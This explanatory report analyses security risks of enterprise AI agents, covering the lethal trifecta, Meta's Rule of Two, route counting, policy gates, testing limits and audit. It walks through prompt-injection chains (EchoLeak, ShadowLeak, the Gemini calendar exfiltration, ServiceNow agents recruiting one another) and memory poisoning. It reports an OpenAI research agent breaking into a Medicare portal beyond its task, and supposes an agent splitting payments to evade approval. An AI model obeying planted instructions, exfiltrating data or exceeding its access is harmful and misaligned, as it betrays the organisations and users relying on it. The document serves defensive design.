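External communication includes web requests as well as email, because an agent can put stolen data into the address of a page it requests. An image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks can carry data out in the same way.

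The accounts-payable agent has all three capabilities spread over a dozen connections, but sometimes a single connector provides all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It could read issues that anyone might have posted, open private code, and create proposed changes that exposed the private code to others.

The newest models resist planted instructions much better than models did in June 2025, when Willison wrote that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with these three capabilities. But the capabilities still determine what an attacker gains when an attempt succeeds.

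Willison also distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he regards 95% as a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing such a filter, an attacker who sent 20 different invoices would get at least one through 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20), though the model might still ignore the instruction inside it. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than this calculation suggests. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

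### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. It builds on Willison's trifecta and on a rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The Chromium rule allows code to combine at most two of these three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Under Meta's rule, an agent may have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

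- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a record or a setting. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable way to validate them.

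The accounts-payable agent has all three, so the company would have to remove one or supervise the agent.

| Property removed | Change to the agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only material that employees have written | It cannot read invoices |
| B | It has no access to the ledger, the contracts or other sensitive systems | It cannot check an invoice or pay it |
| C | It prepares drafts, and a person releases them | Someone has to review every draft |

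Only the last option leaves an agent that can do useful accounts-payable work, and it is close to how Microsoft's Payables Agent works. Microsoft's advice to have employees forward invoices does not remove property A, because the supplier still wrote the invoice.

Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Anything it read online stays in its context, so communication has to stay off for the rest of the session.

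Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Meta does not claim that the rule makes an agent safe. A user may confirm a warning without reading it, and the rule does not address the agent's own mistakes.

### When nothing leaves the company

Suppose the company removes the agent's access to email, payment orders and calendar invitations, so it can only read invoices and update the ledger. A supplier that owes the company an $8,000 refund sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to record the refund as received, and the agent does so. No data has left the company, but the finance department stops asking for the refund.

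The lethal trifecta does not cover this case because the agent cannot communicate externally. Willison acknowledges that his test covers only data theft and that injections can do worse things. Under the Rule of Two, someone would have to review the entry because the agent has all three properties: the invoice is untrustworthy input, the ledger is a sensitive system, and recording the refund changes the ledger's state.

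Willison welcomed the addition of state changes but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A and C. He pointed out that an agent without access to private data could still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, not only to private data, so an agent without B could make changes only where they did not matter, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta replaced the label "safe" with "lower risk".

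Ayzenberg's reply resolves the objection only if the company recognises which of its systems are sensitive. Any finance department would count the ledger as sensitive, but it might overlook a shared spreadsheet of delivery dates, which contains nothing secret. If a program pays invoices based on those dates, an outsider who can alter the spreadsheet can trigger a payment. The company therefore has to consider what depends on each record as well as what the record contains.

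Supervision may also miss an attack that relies on a false claim, because a clerk who checks the agent's draft against an altered invoice will find that the numbers match.

### Counting the routes

The accounts-payable agent takes in four kinds of material that outsiders can write to, reads five sensitive stores and has three ways to send something out. A route for stealing data consists of one input, one store and one exit, so the number of routes is

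4 × 5 × 3 = 60

One route runs from a scanned invoice through the customer records to a calendar invitation. If the company also lets the agent post messages on the supplier portal, there are four exits and

4 × 5 × 4 = 80

One new connection has added 20 routes.

These routes are potential attacks to assess. A route may fail because the model doesn't follow the instruction or because the exit can't carry enough data. For instance, the reference field of a payment order might hold a bank account number but not a whole contract. The company can also address many routes with one restriction. If software allows the agent to invite only employees to meetings, the 20 routes that end in a calendar invitation no longer lead directly to an outsider.

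A company that reviews each connection separately has only 12 reviews to do (4 + 5 + 3) and may reasonably approve every one. The calendar connector seems harmless because it gives no access to customer records, and the customer database seems harmless because the agent cannot send anything from it. Someone has to consider both together to see the danger, but different departments may have approved them months apart.

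The count also leaves out attacks that use no exit, such as the altered ledger. If the agent could write to all five stores, each of the four inputs could corrupt any of them, adding 20 routes (4 × 5). Staff mail belongs in two columns because it holds private data and outsiders can add to it by writing to an employee.

### Three chains in business products

Security researchers have demonstrated complete chains, from an attacker's text to exposed data, in products that companies use.

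| | EchoLeak | Gemini calendar flaw | ServiceNow agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Google Gemini with Google Calendar | ServiceNow Now Assist |
| Entry | An email to an employee | The description in a calendar invitation | The description in a support ticket |
| Data reached | The employee's mail and files | The user's private meetings | A ticket that the attacker could not open |
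| Exit | The web address of an image | A new calendar event | The attacker's own ticket |
| Response | Microsoft fixed its service in May 2025 | A fix followed the private report | ServiceNow called the behaviour intended and updated its documentation |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and files. In January 2025, Aim Security told Microsoft about an attack on Copilot called EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Security's account.

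The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request to a person. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions did not flag it. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with internal material. Copilot then included an image in its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The email had also told Copilot not to mention the email, so at most the employee would have seen a broken image.

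Two other safeguards should have prevented this. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed the link format the attacker used. The other allowed the interface to load images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request.

The exit in this scenario was in the software that displayed Copilot's answers. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a reviewer who looked only at its tools might have missed this exit. The accounts-payable agent could have a similar one. If the notes it writes for a supervisor can display images from the internet, those notes are a fourth exit, and the company has 80 routes to assess.

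One of Meta's examples, a hypothetical travel assistant, suggests a remedy. The assistant may open only web addresses from trusted sources, not addresses it has constructed. To stop EchoLeak, the rule would also have to apply to images that the interface loads.

Microsoft fixed the vulnerability without requiring any action from customers. It was then published on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

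Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system is doubtful. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The attack was more distinctive in requiring no click from the employee, although they did have to ask Copilot a question.

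A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The request came from the research agent's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

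### The Gemini calendar flaw

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed an attack that sent data out through a calendar. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, the attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday.

To answer, Gemini read the day's events, including the attacker's. It then summarised the victim's private meetings, put the summary into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event. Gemini was a confused deputy because it used its permission to read the private meetings for an attacker who lacked that permission.

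Creating a calendar entry is a form of communication if the calendar's sharing settings let other people see it. A reviewer might miss this because the entry looks like a change to the user's own records. In the same report, the security company Praetorian made the general point that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may become a way to get data out.

### The ServiceNow agents

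Companies use ServiceNow's platform to manage support tickets and other internal work. AppOmni, a security company, tested ServiceNow's Now Assist agents, which can find one another and divide a task among themselves. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As this user, he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into his own.

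An administrator later asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could read and summarise tickets but could not carry out the ticket's instruction alone, so the platform found a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

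The attack worked because the agents ran with the administrator's permissions. By default, Now Assist agents use the permissions of the user who starts the interaction, even when they act on text that someone else wrote. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and to send data out by email where the platform had email enabled.

The attacker needed an account, so the threat came from an insider or someone who had taken over an employee's login. Outsiders could pose the same threat if a company let customers file tickets that its agents read.

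ServiceNow's security team told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and the company clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that it was not a bug in the AI, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025). But customers often don't realise that the default settings put agents deployed to the same channel into one team and let them find one another. Each ServiceNow customer has to check its own settings, whereas Microsoft could fix Copilot for everyone at once.

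AppOmni recommends that a person approve each use of a tool that can change records or send email. It also recommends dividing agents into separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot recruit one that changes them. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its main recommendations use ServiceNow's own settings.

### Why limiting each agent may not be enough

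The first ServiceNow agent had few powers, but it belonged to a team of agents that together had many more. A company that assessed only that agent would have underestimated what a malicious ticket could do.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured how injections spread among six agents that analysed financial documents. It tested 14 kinds of attack with 50 malicious texts each, and counted an attack as successful if it made an agent act outside its intended scope. Attacks through tool output, such as a retrieved document, succeeded in 43% of attempts, and attacks through messages between agents succeeded in 31%.

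The researchers then limited each agent to the tools for its role and enforced the limits in software outside the models. In their tests, this stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. However, the success rate of attacks between agents stayed at 31%, because a misled agent could still mislead another. Systems therefore need to limit both the tools each agent can use and which agents can ask one another for help.

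These rates are probably not typical of current products. Paul and Nandy used three older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported the highest of the three rates for each attack. But they used a fixed set of texts for each attack, and an adaptive attacker might do better.

They also tested cryptographic signatures on messages between agents, which reduced the success rate of attacks through those messages to 2.8%. A signature shows which agent sent a message but not whether an outsider has misled that agent. In the ServiceNow case, the request to the second agent came through the platform's normal process, so checking the sender alone would not have stopped it.

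### Demonstrations and criminal use

All of these attacks were demonstrations by security researchers. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that ShadowLeak is not evidence of a campaign against real victims either. AppOmni created both the malicious ticket and the user who filed it.

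The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because these attacks are hard to notice. EchoLeak's email included instructions for Copilot to hide its source, Gemini gave the user a normal answer, and ShadowLeak could bypass the logs a company would normally search.

The attacks also entered as text, through emails, a calendar invitation and a support ticket. *Compositional Threat Analysis*, published in August 2026, still uses the two email attacks from 2025 as its examples of injection combined with privileged connectors. The closest demonstration that began with an image is the attack on Gemini CLI, in which a downscaled image led the agent to email out calendar data. None of these cases began with a scanned document or a recorded call.

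The format of the input affects how likely the model is to follow an instruction, but not necessarily what happens next. If an instruction in a scan or transcript misleads the accounts-payable agent, the agent has the same access to contracts and the same ways to send data out as if the instruction had come from an email. The text cases are therefore good evidence of what an injected image could do in a business system, but not of how often it would succeed.

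### Disclosure by combination

An agent can also reveal confidential information without being attacked, even if it has permission to read every source it uses. Suppose a company buys cartons from two suppliers that know about each other. One asks whether the company's total purchases qualify for a volume discount. The agent finds the total cost in the ledger and the total quantity in a warehouse report in the staff mail. It replies that the company bought 50,000 cartons last month for $21,000.

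The supplier knows that it sold the company 30,000 cartons at $0.45 each, or $13,500 in all. By subtracting these figures from the two totals in the reply, it can work out that the other supplier sold 20,000 cartons for $7,500, or $0.375 each. It needed both totals to find its rival's price, even though the reply didn't name the rival or quote its contract.

Ordinary access checks would allow this because the clerk who uses the agent is allowed to read both the ledger and the warehouse report. A filter that looks for confidential documents would find two harmless totals, and a clerk who reviewed the draft might also see nothing wrong. The harm depends on who receives the answer and what that person already knows.

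One cautious rule is to send an answer only to people who could open every source behind it. This would have stopped the reply about the cartons, because the supplier can open neither source. But it would also stop the agent from telling a supplier when the company paid the supplier's invoice, since the payment date comes from the ledger, which the supplier can't open.

The company could instead approve particular facts for release, such as the status and date of a supplier's own payments. It would still have to check what those facts reveal together. If one employee approved releasing total costs and another approved releasing total quantities, the agent could send both, and the supplier could work out the rival's price. Five stores allow 26 combinations of two or more, and the individual facts within them allow many more, so reviewing every combination by hand is hardly practical. A short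 list of permitted answers to outsiders is easier to check than everything an agent might write.

The Gemini flaw shows how an attacker can deliberately cause a related kind of disclosure. The user had permission to see each private meeting, but some people who could see the new event did not. When Gemini copied a summary of those meetings into the event, the meetings' privacy settings no longer protected the information.

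### Planted content that persists

An attacker's text can take effect long after it arrives. Miggo's invitation had no effect until the victim asked about their schedule, and AppOmni's ticket had none until an administrator opened it with an agent. Text in a mailbox, calendar or shared folder can affect any agent that reads it later, including one the company installs after the text arrives.

The danger is harder to trace when an agent saves something based on that text. Many agents have a memory made up of saved notes, which the software adds to the context in later sessions. Suppose a supplier's invoice in March leads the agent to save a note that the finance department has confirmed the supplier's new bank account. In April, a clerk starts a new session and asks the agent to pay the supplier. The agent finds the note and uses the new account. The invoice is no longer in the context, and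 nothing in the note shows that the claim came from the supplier.

The Rule of Two applies to one session at a time, so it can miss this attack. In March the agent reads an untrustworthy invoice and writes a note (properties A and C). If the company does not treat the notes as a sensitive system, the agent seems to lack property B. In April the agent reads internal records and makes a payment (properties B and C). If the company trusts the notes because the agent wrote them, the agent seems to lack property A. Each session seems to comply with the rule, but together they let an outsider's claim lead to a payment.

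Meta's example of a coding agent suggests a partial solution. That agent has access to important systems, so software filters what it reads by author. To filter the agent's notes the same way, the software would have to record what the agent had read before it wrote each note. A note based on an invoice would then keep the invoice's untrusted label. Without such records, the company should count the agent's memory as a fifth input, which raises the number of routes for theft from 60 to 75 (5 × 5 × 3).

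Shared files expose several agents to the same problem at once, as when a notetaker copies a supplier's claim into a meeting summary that other agents search. A configuration file like the one in the OpenClaw demonstration is worse, because the agent loads it as trusted instructions.

Persistence also makes it harder to recover from an attack. A vendor can block the route an attacker used to send data out, but the malicious email may still be in the mailbox, where another agent with a different route out could read it. Deleting the email does not delete the notes and summaries that agents based on it. To find those, the company needs a record of which sources each agent read before writing them.

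## Why unpredictable agents are hard to authorise

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the routes open to an attacker, so the company would like its accounts-payable agent to have only the permissions each invoice requires. To grant only those, the company would have to know in advance what the agent will do. People often explain why this is difficult by calling agents "non-deterministic", a term they use for three different things: random variation, open-ended planning and outside influence.

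### Three meanings of non-determinism

Random variation means that the same input can produce different outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Developers can switch this off by always taking the most probable token. Some variation can remain, because computers round numbers and the order of an addition can affect the last digit. In the arithmetic that most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may group its requests differently from one moment to the next, which can change the order of the additions inside the model. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one is picked, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ too. Engineers can prevent this by fixing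 the order of the additions, but this usually makes the model slower.

An agent with open-ended planning decides its steps only during the task. Zhou and Zhang point out that it may discover a resource or choose a different tool only after examining intermediate results. For example, nobody can tell whether the accounts-payable agent will need access to a contract until it has read the invoice.

Outside influence means that people other than the user can affect what the agent does, for example by hiding an instruction in a scan or supplying a false account number.

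If an engineer removes all random variation from an agent, the same invoice handled in the same circumstances will always lead to the same tool calls. But the company still doesn't know which systems the agent will open for a new invoice. Removing the variation also helps an attacker who has tested a planted instruction on a copy of the model, because an instruction that works once will work every time the circumstances match.

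A program can be random and still easy to authorise. For example, a program that picks 50 paid invoices at random each day for an auditor to check needs only permission to read the ledger.

### Why a fixed grant does not fit

The difficulty with least privilege comes from open-ended planning. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Under least privilege, a grant contains only the permissions that the task needs, so whoever writes it must know the required operations in advance.
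2. An agent selects its operations while it works.
3. A grant fixed in advance will therefore either include permissions that a particular run does not use or lack one that a legitimate run needs.

Suppose the agent must confirm that the company agreed to a price before paying an invoice. It can look up the purchase order if the invoice quotes an order number, or the contract price if the supplier works under a standing contract. If an employee ordered an urgent repair by email, the agent has to search staff mail for the message.

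| Permission | Purchase order plan | Contract plan | Staff mail plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier file | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Issue a payment order | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Read purchase orders | Needed | | |
| Read contracts | | Needed | |
| Search staff mail | | | Needed |

Each plan needs three permissions, and together the plans need five. Granting the agent all five leaves every run with two permissions it does not use. While the agent handles an invoice with an order number, it can still read contracts and search the mail, and an instruction hidden in that invoice can exploit both permissions.

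If the company grants only the three permissions for the purchase order plan, the agent cannot complete the other two plans. If the company receives 2,000 invoices a day and 80% quote an order number, the agent would have to send the other 400 back to a clerk. With only the two permissions that all the plans share, it could not process any invoices.

The sender can also influence the agent's choice of plan without planting an instruction. A supplier who leaves out the order number makes the agent more likely to search the staff mail, which may already contain a misleading message from the supplier.

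Trimming the permissions to fit the agent's plan is not enough, because the plan itself may be needlessly intrusive. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a report that an agent could prepare on local systems or by sending a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. The outside service may need every permission that its plan includes, even though local processing would produce an equally good report with less disclosure. They therefore want agents to compare plans before anyone assigns permissions. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q. Let A(π) be the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions available under the current grant. The agent then looks for

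π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

If an invoice quotes an order number and the supplier also has a contract, two of the plans would work, and the agent could finish without being granted access to contracts. Other plans are harder to compare. One may involve opening sensitive internal records, while another involves disclosing less sensitive ones to an outside service. In such cases, Zhou and Zhang suggest keeping a set of adequate plans and stating their trade-offs, because no single ranking suits every policy.

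The company can also partly avoid the dilemma by not fixing the agent's access in advance. Zhou and Zhang propose giving the agent limited access to explore the task, letting it look for a plan within its current permissions, and treating any further access as a separate request. Microsoft's guidance recommends a minimal standing role, with extra permissions that expire when the work is done.

Whenever an invoice has no order number, software could give the agent access to contracts without input from the model. It is harder to write a rule for when the agent may search staff mail. If the agent has to request that access, the reasons it gives may come from the invoice. If 5% of invoices require that access, someone will receive 100 requests a day and may stop reading them carefully.

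### The case for deterministic boundaries

The best objection to the argument from least privilege is that a company may not need to predict an agent's plan if it can check each action as the agent proposes it. A policy gate applies the same rules to a tool call whether it came from a sensible plan, a random choice or a planted instruction. For example, a rule against paying accounts outside the supplier file blocks those payments in all three cases.

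Bhattarai and Vu develop it into a general case for deterministic boundaries, meaning controls outside the model that always give the same answer to the same request. In their design, the model can only choose from a finite list of action types. A function σ takes the action, its parameters and the context, such as the user's identity and the scope of the session, and returns either "allow" or "deny". If programmers have implemented σ correctly and every action must pass through it, no output from the model can bring about an action that σ denies. The model can still propose one, but the proposal has no effect. (The guarantee also assumes that nothing relevant changes between the check and the action.)

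Bhattarai and Vu support this with the history of computer security. Buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting all arose because systems could execute data as code. Engineers dealt with them through memory protection, parameterised queries and browser rules about which scripts may run, rather than relying on the system to recognise malicious input.

Bhattarai and Vu also offer a theorem about the limits of training. They claim that for any system that separates commands from data using only the content of the text and the model's own computation, an attacker can write text that has a nonzero probability of making the model treat data as a command.

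The proof is only a sketch, and it largely assumes what it sets out to prove, that an attacker can imitate any pattern a model has learned to trust. A probability above zero could also be tiny. But the practical case for a gate does not depend on the theorem, because a company can read a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts and work out what it will do. Nobody can yet do that reliably with a model's learned behaviour.

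Employees are unpredictable too, and companies authorise them without knowing which files they will open on a given day. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) replies that an agent with a person's credential gets that person's access but doesn't use it as a person normally would. A clerk opens a record on a screen and chooses what to copy elsewhere, whereas an agent can collect every record within reach, and text in those records can influence its next call.

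### Permitted calls that should not happen

A simple gate may check only whether the agent is allowed to perform a type of operation on a given system. It can approve every call correctly and still let the agent do something the user never authorised.

An agent may use a permission for the wrong purpose. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise the issues in one engineering project but holds a credential for many projects. The issue tracker accepts requests for any of those projects, although the job involves only one. Similarly, the permission that lets the accounts-payable agent check prices in contracts also lets it open a rival's contract.

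The arguments may be wrong. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send an approved summary to Alice. The software records this correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail server accepts the credential as genuine and would deliver the summary to Bob just as readily. Each component applies its own rule correctly, but the restriction to Alice has been lost between them. Zhou and Zhang write the condition for avoiding such losses as

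α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the policy that the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow, α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The controls allow sending the summary to Bob, but the policy does not permit it, so the condition fails.

Actions that are each allowed may combine into something that shouldn't be. Suppose any payment over $5,000 needs a manager's approval. An agent could avoid that check by splitting a $12,000 invoice into three payments of $4,000. It might do this without an attacker, because it gets the invoice paid. The two totals that revealed a carton supplier's price were also harmless separately.

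Defenders of the gate can answer that better rules would catch all of this. Software can compare the payee with the supplier file, limit the agent to the records for the current job, and add up related payments. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda tested a prototype of their own system, which controls both the agent's calls and the data they return. They ran 3,621 trials with four models against simulated versions of ServiceNow and Jira, another product for managing work. In some tasks, an attacker adapted to the agent's responses.

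A trial counted as a failure if protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The main comparison was between agents that had only written instructions about the limits and agents that also worked behind the gate.

| Outcome | Written instructions only | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requests fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |

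Agents fulfilled fewer requests with the gate, but many of the requests they fulfilled without it involved a leak or a forbidden change. The share of trials in which agents did useful work without such a failure rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2).

Some information still escaped. Four answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had reconstructed without ever having it in its context. In another trial, the number of records returned revealed information about the records the gate had removed. The evaluation also left out cumulative limits and rules about the order of events. It is therefore good evidence that a gate can handle wrong purposes and wrong arguments, at least in a simulated system, but not that it can handle wrong combinations.

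The argument from least privilege still holds, but in a weaker form. A company can set a firm limit on an unpredictable agent's actions, because a properly enforced limit applies whatever the agent plans. However, it cannot closely fit a fixed set of permissions to each run. Someone also still has to think ahead about the task, though they now write rules instead of listing operations.

How hard the rules are to write depends on the action. A payment order has only a few fields, and software can check most of them against company records. An email to a supplier may be improper because of a single sentence, and rules can hardly anticipate every such sentence. Bhattarai and Vu accept that their design does not prevent a user with permission to send email from sending a harmful one. Unused permissions are the main remaining problem for payments, but the original argument still mostly holds for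 free text.

### What testing can establish

Rules take work to write, so a company may prefer to test the agent until it seems reliable and then give it a broad grant. Suppose the agent handles 300 ordinary invoices without a failure. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. This is about 5% when p is 1%, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% at the 95% confidence level. (The slightly more cautious formula used for the evidence-carrying agents gives 1.3%.) At 2,000 invoices a day, a 1% failure rate means 20 failures a day. The company would need about 6,000 runs without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

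The company learns more from repeating a test on the same invoice only if the agent's output varies randomly. In that case, one correct result does not show that the agent will handle the invoice correctly next time. If the agent always gives the same output for the same input, running one invoice 300 times amounts to a single test.

Repetition also helps attackers. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

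1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Sending 100 invoices costs almost nothing, and one success may be enough to redirect a large payment.

Neither calculation bounds the failure rate when an attacker chooses the input. The 1% bound applies to invoices like those in the test, but an attacker looks for an invoice that makes the agent fail every time. If one wording in a million has this effect, even 6,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it by experimenting on a similar model could use it repeatedly.

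An automated search accounted for most of the Repeat-After-Me attack's success against Claude Opus 4.7. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), US government testers first thought two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, but then combined them with an agent hijacking attack that worked about half the time.

A test result also applies only to the set-up the company tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* said a system may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change. The expert also argued that evaluators must examine the whole sequence of actions, because the danger developed over many steps.

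Zhou and Zhang recommend evaluating both the agent's behaviour and the unauthorised effects that its controls would still allow. If the agent never misuses its access to staff mail in 300 runs, a test of its behaviour finds no problem, but inspecting its permissions would show that it could have read every message.

### The Medicare portal

An agent can exceed its task without being attacked. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline that draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

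The agent found that the server would run commands submitted through the page where the public requests reports, even from a visitor without an account. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Australia's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

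OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the models had accessed government websites in ways nobody had directed. None of these accounts mentions an outsider who planted an instruction.

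Open-ended planning seems to have caused the break-in. A list of operations for a research task would not include breaking into a server, but the agent did so after its earlier requests failed. A rule that checked only the website's address might not have helped, because the agent broke in through the content of its requests to a public interface. The portal's security also failed, since the server carried out instructions that it should have rejected.

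The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary business products. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An accounts-payable agent would normally run on a released model with fewer tools. But if the task itself led the agent to the breach, a filter for planted instructions would have found nothing to block.

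### Access reviews and audit

In an access review, a manager checks an account's permissions and removes those it no longer needs. For a conventional program, the manager can ask the programmers which operations the code contains. For an agent, the main evidence is often a log of the permissions it has used, which can be misleading. If the agent needs a permission only for year-end corrections, the log will show no use of it between April and June. The agent may also use a permission every day without needing it, for instance if it searches staff mail when it could have looked up a purchase order.

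Permissions also tend to accumulate. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent broad read access for a simple job and later asks it to fix the problems it finds. The team then grants more access than the repairs require, because nobody redesigns the role. Microsoft recommends regular reviews, separate roles for reading and writing, and an analysis of what the permissions allow in combination.

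It also recommends a new approval whenever a workflow changes materially. This is hard to apply to an agent whose workflow can change with every invoice. The company could instead require a new approval after specific events, such as a change of model, a new connector or revised standing instructions. Earlier test results may also stop applying after these events.

After an incident, an auditor needs to know who authorised an action, under which role, and whether it was within the intended scope. Microsoft warns that a log may record the tool call but none of this information. It recommends that each entry include the agent's identity, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the time and any user the agent was acting for. An identifier should also link the agent's request to its effects in other systems. Microsoft considers a log of only the model's replies useless for an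 investigation.

Even a complete record of actions does not show why the agent chose them. An auditor can read an ordinary program's code or run it again with the same input. Running an agent again may produce a different plan, because of random variation or because a web page or mailbox has changed in the meantime. The company therefore has to save the agent's context, model version and settings. If random variation is also removed, an auditor who still has access to the same model can repeat the run exactly. The saved context will contain confidential data, so it needs its own access restrictions. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because it may repeat a false claim that misled the agent.

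Records also help only if someone examines them in time. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August, almost two months after it happened, while reviewing "billions" of past evaluation and training runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September at an address for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the email the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

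OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Kwon said that this had allowed the company to report another breach to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. Such an alarm depends on a definition of expected behaviour, which is much easier to write for an accounts-payable agent that needs a few known websites than for a research agent that can visit any website.

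## Checks that go stale and authority that is passed on

A gate that checks every tool call can still let a bad payment through if a fact changes after the check. Suppose the accounts-payable agent compares an invoice with the supplier file at 10:00, finds the same account number in both, and queues the payment for the evening. At 15:00 a fraudster tricks an employee into changing the supplier's bank details. The queued order names the supplier but not the account, so at 18:00 the payment software looks up the new account and pays the fraudster.

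This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Operating systems have long had the same problem with files. A program checks that a file name refers to a harmless file, but an attacker makes the name refer to a different file before the program opens it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard repairs. The program can hold on to the file itself instead of its name, or the system can combine the check and the use in one operation.

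For the payment, holding on to the thing checked means writing the account number into the order. The order then cannot pick up the fraudster's number, but it would also miss a genuine change and might pay an account the supplier has closed. To avoid this, the company can give each supplier record a version number. The order includes the version the agent checked, and the payment software pays only if the record still has that version. The software has to compare the versions and release the money as one indivisible step, or the record could still change in the short gap between the two.

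### Long tasks, queues and retries

An agent that reads 40 invoices before paying any relies on values that may have changed since it read them, and nothing in its context marks them as out of date. A queue can add hours or days of delay, during which a manager may withdraw an approval. Zhou and Zhang add that when an agent gives part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent, the sub-agent may keep working after the first agent has changed its plan.

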